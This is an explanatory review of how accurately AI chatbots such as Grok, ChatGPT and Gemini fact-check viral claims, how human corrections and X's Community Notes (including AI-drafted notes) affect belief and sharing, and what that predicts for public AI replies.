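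Starting in February 2026, Full Fact looked for mistakes by asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions about claims it was about to debunk. It asked again once its article was online. In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. Of the 33 made before publication, 27 concerned images or video. The next table shows how many of those 33 errors each model made. Several models often made the same mistake, so the numbers add up to more than 33.

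| Model | Errors before Full Fact's article appeared |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so these are not error rates. Its questions were also harder than the average request, because they were about misinformation it had chosen to write about. Still, Full Fact asked all the models the same kind of question, and Grok made more than twice as many mistakes as any other. It mistook AI-generated pictures of burning ambulances and of an Iranian child's funeral for real ones, and a fire in Glasgow for a missile strike on Tel Aviv.

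Publishing the article often led to corrections. All the models that had treated a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real changed their answers. Sometimes a new mistake replaced the old one. Grok withdrew a quotation that it had wrongly attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but its new answer was that he was not the mayor.

Users rarely ask Grok whether an image or video is authentic, so its weakness at judging authenticity normally has little effect on its average accuracy, but the effect is much larger during a war. DFRLab found that nearly half of Grok's posts about the June 2025 conflict concerned verification and misinformation.

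### Whether newer models do better

Newer models probably do make fewer mistakes, but the evidence is thin. In Full Fact's trial, Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer mistakes than the two older Gemini models, although it still shared seven with them. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI made a similar point about ChatGPT, and added that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files.

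Two other tests from 2026 had different results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots in January, including Grok and Meta AI, on ten false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. By August, another test had found better results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard wrote based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. According to Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026), the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The two tests used different questions, so the difference in results doesn't show that chatbots improved over those seven months.

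In October, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported the results of asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and on some of the more sensitive questions no model repeated the central falsehood. The errors were mostly outdated figures, rules for one part of the UK presented as applying to all of it, and answers that changed from one day to the next. These questions are easier than judging whether a new video is real, and better results on them are little evidence of how Grok would handle the next war.

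These findings don't settle how accurate the replies on X are today. Full Fact notes that outsiders can't tell which version of a model people are using in an app. The companies complained that tests through the API make their products look worse than they are. But Renault and colleagues found that the API versions of Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot that people tag on X.

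## What fact-checks written by people do to belief

People who read an accurate correction usually believe the false claim less afterwards. Researchers have found this in many countries, but they still disagree about how large the change is outside a survey, how quickly it fades, and whether corrections also make people doubt things that are true. Human corrections have been tested in far more experiments than public AI replies, so those experiments are the best starting point for predicting how an AI reply affects a bystander's beliefs.

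### How far a correction moves belief

Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, ran experiments at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They tested 22 fact-checks, two of them in all four countries. On average, a fact-check lowered belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 on a five-point scale. That scale has four steps from bottom to top, so the drop is about 15 belief points:

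0.59 / 4 × 100 ≈ 15

Seeing the false claim without a fact-check raised belief by less than 0.07, or under 2 belief points, so most of the belief that the fact-checks removed must have been there before the survey began.

Older studies found smaller effects. Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, combined 30 estimates covering 20,963 people and found that fact-checks moved political beliefs by d = 0.29. This is roughly 8 belief points if the standard deviation is about 29 points, as it was in a recent American survey. The effect was weaker when a fact-check used a graded truth scale, refuted only part of a claim, or dealt with a statement from an election campaign. It also depended on people's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge. The weaker effect of partial refutations matters for Grok, which gives a mixed verdict on about a fifth of the posts it answers.

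Newer reviews also find that debunking reduces false beliefs. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking does not eliminate these beliefs and that it works best with a detailed explanation of why the claim is wrong. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which fact-checks and alternative explanations modestly reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

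### What survives a correction

Suppose a rumour spreads that a town's mayor has been arrested. People who never heard it rate the claim at 20 belief points, those who heard it at 60, and those who heard both the rumour and a correction at 35. The correction lowered belief by 25 points but left it 15 points higher than among people who never heard the rumour. Psychologists call this remaining effect the continued influence of misinformation.

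Much of a false belief can remain after a correction. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) found strong correction effects (d = 1.14 to 1.33) but also strong persistence of the false belief (d = 0.75 to 1.06).

The two quantities are easy to confuse. Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín wrote in the abstract of their meta-analysis that attempts to debunk science misinformation were, on average, not successful (d = 0.11). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this figure pooled two different effects. The meta-analysis had counted the effect of corrections as positive and the misinformation's remaining effect as negative. Applied to the mayor example, this method gives (25 − 15) / 2 = 5 points, which looks like failure even though the correction undid 25 points of a 40-point rise.

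In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) estimated the two effects separately from the same data and got d = 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) said they had never claimed that corrections have no effect, and estimated the correction effect at 0.39. They added that studies with weak corrections seem to be missing from the published record, in which case 0.39 is probably too high.

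Simmons thinks nobody should quote these averages, because the studies behind them differ too much. That may be too strict for a rough forecast, but the differences are a good reason to give more weight to experiments in which the fact-check resembles a reply in a thread.

### Short comments under a post

The closest human equivalent of a public AI reply is a stranger's comment saying that a post is false. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) tested such comments on 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, who all read them as bystanders.

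Each participant saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six false and three true. One group saw no comments. Another saw a short debunking comment on each of four false posts, and a third saw the same comments with a link to a news organisation's fact-check. The link preview showed the headline and the outlet, but participants could not click it. Participants then rated each claim from 0 (not at all accurate) to 3 (very accurate). The table converts the results to belief points.

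| Country | Belief without a comment | Drop after a comment | Drop after a comment with a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | about 30 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Brazil | about 50 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| India | about 50 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

Only the 5.3-point drop in India was statistically significant in the main analysis. But all six estimates were in the same direction, so the most likely explanation is a real effect of 2 to 4 points that samples of 1,000 people per country were too small to detect reliably. The British result is partly due to most participants there already doubting the false posts, which left less room for belief to fall.

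The links added about 1.7 points across the three countries, which could be due to chance. Grok named a source or gave a link in fewer than a third of its answers. If links add so little, Grok's answers may be nearly as persuasive without them, though leaving them out still makes wrong answers harder to catch.

Who writes a correction may not matter much. Altay and colleagues cite an experiment in which corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects. Meta-analyses tend to find that corrections from experts work better, but they compare studies that also differ in other ways.

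One likely reason the comments did so much less than Porter and Wood's fact-checks is length, since a short comment has no room for the detailed explanation that works best. Another may be that the comments were tested under more realistic conditions. Walter and colleagues, quoted by Chan and Albarracín, conclude that the effect of fact-checks becomes negligible as experiments come to resemble everyday exposure. Even the Facebook experiment overstates the effect comments would have in everyday use, because it showed them to everybody and asked directly about accuracy. Someone scrolling through X may skip the reply or not be thinking about accuracy.

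### How long the change lasts

Most of the effects Porter and Wood found lasted more than two weeks, but other studies have found faster decay. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, followed 6,983 people in two experiments and found that the effects of fact-checks largely faded within two weeks. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, surveyed their American participants again after one week and found no remaining effect.

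Part of the difference may come from the size of the initial effect. If belief drops 15 points and half of the remaining change disappears each week, nearly 4 points are left after two weeks, which a large experiment can detect. A 3-point drop fading at the same rate would leave less than 1 point, which almost no survey would detect.

Chae and colleagues also found that a fact-check's effect lasted longer for participants who later got a short reminder to think about accuracy. Their account, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), explains that people may still remember the correction but not think of it when they see the claim again. Forgetting matters too. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, corrections lasted longest when they showed both the false headline and the true one, largely because people were better at recognising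 later that they had seen a correction.

Someone who sees a popular rumour in five threads on X may also see "@grok is this true?" five times, with an answer each time. These answers could serve as reminders, but nobody seems to have tested whether they work like the reminders in the experiment, and the reader would also be seeing the rumour five times.

### Beliefs change more than attitudes

A person can accept that a politician said something false and still vote for them. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) tested this with fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 campaign. The fact-checks made people's factual beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how people felt about him.

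Hoes and colleagues similarly found that most of the interventions they tested did not change trust in journalists, scientists, the government and other institutions. They had thought one of their fact-checks might lower trust in public institutions because it emphasised the politician or outlet behind a false claim. Altay and colleagues also doubt that changes in belief reliably lead to changes in attitudes or behaviour. A person's view of a politician or a vaccine depends on many beliefs, loyalties and experiences, so correcting one belief is unlikely to change it much.

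### The fear that corrections backfire

For several years, many researchers thought that corrections could make false beliefs stronger. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. Researchers had two main explanations for this backfire effect. A correction might threaten people's political views and prompt them to think of counterarguments, or it might make the false claim feel familiar, and therefore true, by repeating it.

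Later studies mostly failed to find the effect. Thomas Wood, quoted in IET's *Fact checking shown to be highly effective in four country study*, said that when he began this work, researchers generally thought corrections made people more entrenched. He and Porter found no sign of this in the four countries they studied. Poor measurement may explain some of the early results. People answer survey questions a little differently each time, so some will seem to move away from a correction by chance. This can look like a pattern when a study divides people into small political groups.

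In *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) tested for the backfire effect under conditions meant to favor it. They used real posts about the 2024 Paris Olympics, some on heated subjects such as transgender athletes and vaccine requirements. Before the Games, people in the United States, France and South Africa rated three false and three true posts, seeing a fact-check after each rating. About three weeks later, 606 of them rated those posts again along with six new ones.

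The corrections showed no sign of backfiring. Participants gave the corrected false claims 43 belief points and the new false claims 44, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the corrections also had almost no lasting benefit on average. Only two of the six corrections, about COVID-19 vaccines and an energy drink, still had a significant effect.

The experiment found a small side effect. Participants guessed that 56 in 100 of their fellow citizens would believe a corrected false claim, compared with 54 for a new one. People who see a correction may infer that many others believed the claim. A public question to Grok might have the same effect, since it shows that at least one person was unsure.

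Backfire may still happen in some cases. Wack and colleagues cite research in which fact-checks from political opponents were more likely to cause it. For most readers, the bigger risk is that the correction has no effect. *Fact-checking works* (2024), a review by Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation with an interest in the result, reports that warning labels cut belief in false posts by 27.6% overall and still cut it by 12.9%, roughly half as much, among people who distrust fact-checkers.

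### Doubts about true claims

A correction can also change how people judge claims it doesn't mention. Hoes and colleagues showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong a mock Facebook feed containing either fact-checks, advice on spotting false news, news coverage of misinformation, or none of these. Participants then rated false and true statements on a four-point scale.

The fact-check that emphasised who had made a false claim lowered Americans' belief in false statements by about 12 points and in true statements by about 3.5 points. Another version, which focused on the claim itself, lowered belief in false statements by about the same amount without significantly increasing doubt about true ones. In Poland, only the claim-focused version significantly increased doubt about true statements, by about 5 points. None of the effects in Hong Kong were significant. These mixed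 results suggest that the increase in doubt is real but small, and that the exact wording of the fact-check doesn't explain it.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much false information people see. With the American figures for the fact-check that named the source, and a share f of false claims, average accuracy improves only if

12 × f > 3.5 × (1 − f)

The fact-check makes people more accurate on average only if more than about 23% of the claims they see are false. Grok rates roughly half of the posts people ask it about as false, so the fact-check would improve accuracy on those posts. In an ordinary news feed with 5% false claims, it would make people less accurate by almost 3 points on average. Hoes and colleagues argue more generally that because most people see far more true news than false news, even a slight rise in scepticism could outweigh the gain. But the fact-checks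 did improve Americans' discernment, and the increase in doubt disappeared within a week, as did the other effects.

Corrections can also have the opposite side effect. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made headlines without them seem more accurate. Wack and colleagues describe this implied truth effect and the remedy Pennycook's team tested, labeling true headlines as "verified" so that people could no longer assume a headline without a warning had passed a check.

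Altay and colleagues found neither effect in their Facebook experiment. Comments under some false posts did not significantly change belief in the uncorrected false posts or in the true ones. A comment from a stranger probably doesn't make people think somebody is checking every post. Public AI replies are similar, because they appear only when a user asks, and they confirm posts about as often as they reject them. Readers therefore have little reason to think Grok has approved a post without a reply.

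### Confirming that a claim is true

Fact-checkers rarely rate claims as true. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true", and the share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. Among organisations with at least 500 fact-checks, the median share was 1.1%. Fact-checkers have limited time and tend to choose claims that are spreading, important and possible to check, so they have little reason to check an accurate claim that few people doubt. The share can be much higher when readers choose the questions. Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation that answers questions from its readers, judged 73.7% of the claims it checked to be true.

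The shortage of fact-checks that confirm claims also limits the research. Walter and colleagues planned to include them in their meta-analysis but dropped them because there were too few studies.

Fact-checks are needed, though. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined data from 194,438 people in 40 countries. People were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32).

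Confirmations worked much better than corrections in the Olympics experiment. Before the Games, participants rated their belief in the true posts at 57 points on average. About three weeks after seeing the posts confirmed, they rated them at 76. New true posts averaged 52.

| Posts rated after the Games | Seen earlier with a fact-check | New |
|---|---|---|
| False | 43 | 44 |
| True | 76 | 52 |

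Wack and colleagues think the fact-checks caused the improvement because participants rated the old and new posts at the same time, but the comparison doesn't fully support that. The old true posts were also more familiar, and repetition alone can make a statement seem truer. Events and news coverage during the Games may also have confirmed some of them. The experiment had no group that saw the true posts without a fact-check, so it can't separate these causes. Because familiarity strengthens confirmations and weakens corrections, it could explain why only the effects of the corrections faded. But earlier laboratory studies have had conflicting results on whether the effects of confirmations last longer.

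People also seem more willing to share confirmations. *Framing fact-checks as a "confirmation" increases engagement with corrections of misinformation* (2024) found that people in four countries engaged more with posts that stated the accurate information than with posts that warned about the false version.

### Predictions for a short public reply

These findings support fairly specific predictions about a bystander who reads one short, accurate reply and gets no reminder.

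| Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Belief in a false claim that the reply rejects | Falls by 2 to 4 belief points, less if the reader already doubted it |
| Belief in a true claim that the reply confirms | Rises by 2 to 5 points |
| Duration | Most of the effect of a rejection is gone within two weeks; a confirmation may last longer |
| Attitudes and votes | No measurable change |
| Backfire | None on average |
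| Belief in other true claims | Falls by 0 to 3 points, briefly |
| Belief in posts without a reply | No measurable rise |
| Estimate of how many others believe the claim | Rises by up to 2 points |

The first figure comes from the short comments on Facebook. The second is more speculative. A short comment had between an eighth and a quarter of the effect of Porter and Wood's fact-checks, and taking the same fractions of the 19-point rise in the Olympics experiment gives 2 to 5 points. Familiarity may account for much of that rise, so the true figure could be lower.

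The average change in belief across all of a post's readers would be much smaller, because few of them see the reply. If 1 in 100 do, a 3-point change among those who see it averages 0.03 points across all readers. That is far too small to detect in a survey of them, although it could add up over thousands of posts.

Replies that say what actually happened, instead of only calling a post false, should do better than the table suggests. Like the most effective human corrections, they give a reason and replace the false claim with a true one. A few sentences may be enough to do both. Porter and Wood's 15 points is a sensible ceiling for how far a public AI reply would move bystanders, because human fact-checks do not move belief further than that.

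A wrong verdict would presumably push belief in the wrong direction. Almost all the experiments here tested accurate corrections, so they can't show whether readers would resist a false one, and the short comments contained nothing that would have helped readers do so.

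## What Community Notes achieve and where they fall short

Researchers have studied Community Notes, the closest thing X has to corrections attached to posts, both on real posts and in surveys. Once a note appears, the post gets roughly half as many new reposts as it otherwise would, and people who read the note become noticeably less likely to believe the claim. But in two samples from 2026, X displayed notes on only about 7% of false posts. Notes also usually appear after most of the sharing is over.

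### How X chooses which notes to display

Twitter started testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. An early version picked a note if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful, so a political camp could get its notes picked by outnumbering the other side.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described a method to replace that rule. They worked at Twitter, and their method is a form of bridging, which means choosing notes that people who usually disagree with one another both find helpful. A rating counts as 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not. The algorithm predicts each rating from this sum:

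predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The global average reflects how readily raters call notes helpful, and a rater's leniency is how far they depart from that average. A viewpoint is a position on a line that in practice runs roughly from left-wing to right-wing. The algorithm starts with a huge, mostly empty table of who rated which note and looks for the numbers that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings. It isn't told anyone's politics, but people who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints.

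If a rater's and a note's viewpoint scores have the same sign, their product is positive, so the algorithm predicts a good rating. A note's helpfulness score is the part of its ratings that viewpoint and rater leniency can't explain. X displays the note if this score is at least 0.40.

For example, suppose ten equally lenient people rate two notes. Eight are on the left, with a viewpoint of −1, and two are on the right, with a viewpoint of +1. The global average is 0.2.

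| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 8 people on the left | 8 | 7 |
| Helpful ratings from the 2 people on the right | 0 | 1 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 80% | 80% |
| Note viewpoint | −0.50 | −0.19 |
| Note helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Does X display it? | No | Yes |

The numbers for Note A reproduce its ratings exactly:

- Left: 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1
- Right: 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

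Both notes have the same number of helpful ratings, but raters' politics explain most of Note A's support, so its helpfulness score stays below the 0.40 needed to pass. More helpful ratings from the left wouldn't change that. Note B passes because one of the two raters on the right also found it helpful.

The real algorithm estimates all of these numbers at once and adds a penalty for large ones. The penalty on the global average, leniency and helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. The penalty also keeps the score of a note with few ratings close to zero, however much those raters liked it. Notes scoring −0.08 or less get the label "not helpful", and those between the two thresholds get "needs more ratings". The algorithm then drops raters whose early ratings often disagreed with the labels, and runs again. In the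 original data, these filters removed about half of the raters.

Bridging measures agreement among raters, which doesn't guarantee that a note is true. Displayed notes seem to be accurate in at least some fields. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. But the method can't help when the two sides disagree about the facts. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta) describes a viral rumour from June 2026 that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The claim was easy to disprove, and contributors wrote about fifty notes doing so, but X displayed none of them because the raters couldn't agree.

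### What notes do to the spread of a post

Twitter first tested notes by randomly assigning some users to see them during normal use and others not to. Wojcik and colleagues report that users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts with notes attached. These figures don't measure how much notes reduced the posts' overall spread, because when someone decides not to retweet a post, fewer of their followers see it.

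Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated the overall effect of displayed notes in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts for which contributors proposed notes between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these posts, over the 48 hours after its note appeared, with a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts that never got a displayed note. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched the post's views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment the note appeared.

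| | Change in growth after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The effect on the total is much smaller because notes come late. Only about a quarter of the reposts (11.6 / 46.1) and 41% of the views were still to come when the note appeared. That 41% is 1.2 million of the 2.9 million views that an average post in this group would have had without the note. Excluding the views that the note prevented, roughly a million views per post happened with the note attached, although a few very popular posts inflate that average.

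Reposts fell mostly because people who saw the post were less likely to share it. New views fell to 86.5% of the expected number and new reposts to 53.9%, so there were about 38% fewer reposts per view. Twitter found a slightly smaller drop in its own test, though its researchers thought that figure was an underestimate.

Notes that appeared within 12 hours were associated with 24.9% fewer total reposts, while those that took 47 hours or more were associated with 0.1% fewer. After the slowest notes appeared, views grew 13.6% more than expected, perhaps because the notes drew attention to posts that people had stopped looking at.

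A larger study had similar results. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) compared posts with displayed notes to similar posts without them, using data from October 2022 to June 2024. Notes cut reposts made after they appeared by 61.2%, but total reposts by only 14.9%. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, whereas posts took an average of 6.25 hours to get half the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. The researchers estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if X had displayed every note two hours after the post.

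An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023), found no effect. It looked at posts from before and after Twitter made notes visible to all US users in October 2022. Retweets of misleading posts with displayed notes fell by 35.5% compared with other misleading posts. But retweets of posts that contributors had called accurate fell by 39.5% on the same comparison. Twitter never displayed notes on those posts, so something other than the notes probably caused both drops.

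I think the later studies are more informative, because they followed each post over time and could separate reposts before the note from reposts after it. The earlier study had only each post's final total, and notes then took more than two days on average to appear. If only a tenth of a post's reposts were still to come when the note appeared, a note that halved them would lower the total by 5%. The earlier study was too imprecise to detect a drop that small, because the 95% confidence interval for its 35.5% drop ran from 11% to 53%.

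### What notes do to the people they correct

Notes make authors more likely to delete the noted post. In the 2026 study of reposts, a displayed note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. Notes don't seem to make authors more careful afterwards.

Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, or for the same period around a similar post without a displayed note. The note changed the number of posts people wrote by −0.1%, with a margin of error of less than 3 percentage points. The number of posts that an AI model judged misleading didn't fall either.

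The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand wrote 10.2% more posts after their first note. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, but this increase isn't statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. The proportion of their posts that were misleading didn't change measurably, so they seem to have posted more of everything.

A reply in the thread is more direct than a note and might annoy the poster more. Chuai and colleagues cite a field experiment on X in which people who had shared false political news reposted lower-quality, more partisan and more toxic content after being directly corrected. A reply from Grok seems unlikely to do much better with posters, particularly when an opponent has asked for it.

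### What notes do to belief

A drop in reposts doesn't prove that fewer people believe the post. As Slaughter and colleagues point out, some people may still agree with it but not want to say so in public. Researchers have to ask people what they believe to find out how notes affect belief.

In April 2022, Twitter showed some users misleading tweets with notes and others the same tweets without them. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note chosen by the bridging algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim. With a note, 44% strongly disagreed, compared with 29% without one. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

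The researchers also asked participants whether the tweet was accurate, and the notes had no significant effect on the answers. The researchers suspect that people who accept that a specific claim is wrong may still call the tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. For instance, someone might accept that a politician never said a quotation but feel that it captures what the politician believes. A survey that measures only whether people think a post is accurate could therefore miss a real change in belief about the claim.

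*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 1,810 Americans. Each saw 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw no fact-checks. For the others, the misleading posts carried either a real Community Note or a short label saying, without explanation, that experts or other users had found the post misleading. The next table shows the results on scales from 0 to 100.

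| | Trust in the fact-check | Increase in how misleading people found the post |
|---|---|---|
| Label from other users | 57 | 6.0 |
| Label from experts | 59 | 7.1 |
| Community Note | 63 | 9.6 |

People trusted the label from other users slightly less than the one from experts, so the notes' advantage probably comes from the explanation rather than from who wrote it. Notes worked better for Biden supporters (11.0 points) than for Trump supporters (8.1). Trump supporters gained the least trust from the explanation when the false post favored their side.

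Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, asked 102 people to rate claims about homelessness before and after seeing either a mock Community Note or a mock post from Reuters' fact-checkers. Belief in the false claims fell from 55.0 to 47.4 points with notes and from 55.4 to 49.2 with Reuters, and the difference between the two wasn't significant. The experiment was small and had no group without fact-checks, so some people may have changed their ratings because they could tell what the researchers were looking for.

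Vu and Saling also tested notes that confirmed true claims, which X doesn't display. Belief rose 7.4 points with these notes and 2.2 points with the Reuters posts, but again the difference wasn't significant. A correct "true" verdict from Grok might therefore help readers about as much as a correct "false" one.

Together, the experiments suggest that a note lowers belief in a false claim by about 8 to 10 points, compared with 2 to 4 points for short comments on Facebook and 15 for full fact-checks. The estimates for notes and Facebook comments are probably higher than the effects in everyday use, and none of these surveys checked whether the effect lasted.

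### Why most false posts never get a note

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard looked for notes on posts that spread false claims about the vote. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 93.1% had none and 13 had notes, which implies a sample of just under 190 posts. Elon Musk had promoted four of the unflagged posts, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026).

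NewsGuard chose the claims itself, so another sample might have given a different figure. But in Wack and Warren's data from early 2026, X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok had judged false, close to the 6.9% in NewsGuard's sample.

An earlier study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, found better coverage, though 74% of the 283 misleading posts it examined about the 2024 US elections still displayed no accurate note (Fortune, 2024). The two groups picked their posts differently, so this isn't good evidence that coverage has got worse.

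Contributors had written about 2.75 million Community Notes by June 2026. X displays a note only if it has the status "helpful". Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4% of notes written since the start of 2024 had that status. Another 87.1% still had the status "needs more ratings", and raters had rejected only about 3.5%. The share rated helpful has mostly been falling since May 2024.

Since 2024, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of the helpful notes, which are the ones people see. Newcomers are also leaving sooner. Among people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 46% were still writing a year later. That share fell to 40% for those who started in the second half of 2023, then to 34% and 31% for the first and second halves of 2024.

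So far, enough new authors have joined to replace those who leave, and the number of active authors has held at around 40,000 a month since the second half of 2024. It's unclear whether having a note displayed encourages people to stay. The researchers compared new authors whose first note scored just above the 0.40 needed for display with those whose first note fell just short, and couldn't establish a positive effect.

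### AI writers inside Community Notes

X has tried to get more notes written by letting AI systems write them. It began in June 2025, when it released an interface that lets contributors build bots to draft notes (De, Slaughter and colleagues, *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). The bots work on posts that users have flagged, and human raters still decide whether X displays each note.

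Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built such a bot and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X, looked at images and videos, and wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors had written 1,332 notes on the same posts. The researchers compared how human contributors rated the two sets of notes.

Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. Left-leaning raters preferred them by a similar amount, but right-leaning raters by only about 1 point. Raters tended to describe the AI notes as less biased and better sourced. The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a subject on which Grok also does badly.

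X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. The bot could write a note only after enough users had flagged the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The AI notes therefore had less time to collect ratings, which lowered their scores because the algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

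These results show that raters like AI notes, but they don't establish that the notes are accurate. People can find a note neutral and well sourced and still miss an error in it. An AI-written draft gave the Boston protest video the wrong date.

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using contributors' ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Revision usually helped, and the final version scored better on average than the first. But 48.8% of the suggestions contained nothing checkable, and 4.8% only objected to the use of AI.

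| Type of note | Share rated helpful | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Written by humans | 9.0% | 23 |
| Written by AI | 14.1% | 12 |
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |

The low success rate of collaborative notes has a lot to do with the shortage of raters. A note needs at least five ratings to get a score, and only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version of a note came back to rate the second. Collaborative notes do reach posts that others miss, though, since 76.5% of the posts that had one had no other proposed note.

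Together, these studies suggest that AI can draft as many notes as X could use, and that the main limit is now the human attention available to rate them.

### Whether Grok draws effort away from notes

If people can get an answer from Grok in a minute, they might stop requesting, writing and rating notes. Zhou and Hou found that note activity fell after Grok arrived in March 2025, which supports this, but Bobek and colleagues' comparison between posts suggested that the two systems run mostly independently.

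Both findings could be right. If a contributor discovers Grok and quits Community Notes, every post loses a potential note writer, whether or not anyone asked Grok about it, so comparing posts would not reveal the loss. Bobek and colleagues also looked only at displayed notes. A small group of dedicated contributors writes a large share of those, so X could lose many occasional contributors without displaying many fewer notes.

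The longer record gives little reason to blame Grok for the decline in retention. The share of new authors still writing a year later had already dropped from 46% to 40% before Grok arrived, and it then fell by 6 points and 3 points in the next two groups. The share of notes rated helpful started falling ten months before Grok arrived. The number of active authors has stayed about the same.

Zhou and Hou based their projection on three months that also included a change of US president, which may have produced an unusual amount of material to check. Grok has probably taken some casual activity away from Community Notes, but there's little sign that readers see many fewer notes as a result.

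Losing raters would hurt Community Notes more than losing writers, because AI can write notes but X still relies on people to rate them. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues count about 605,000 people who write or rate notes in a month, but they don't report how that number changed when Grok arrived.

### What notes predict for AI replies

Public AI replies can explain why a claim is false, and the explanation seems to be what makes a note more persuasive than a simple label. But unlike bridged notes, the replies are not selected for their appeal to both sides. In Twitter's survey of December 2021, people who saw notes picked by any of the methods Twitter was testing were 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, while those who saw notes picked by bridging were 41% less likely. If unselected replies have about half the effect of bridged notes, an accurate reply would lower belief by 4 or 5 points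 in a survey, slightly more than the Facebook comments suggested. The advantage of bridging may be smaller than that, however, since bridged notes made people only 26% less likely to agree in the next survey.

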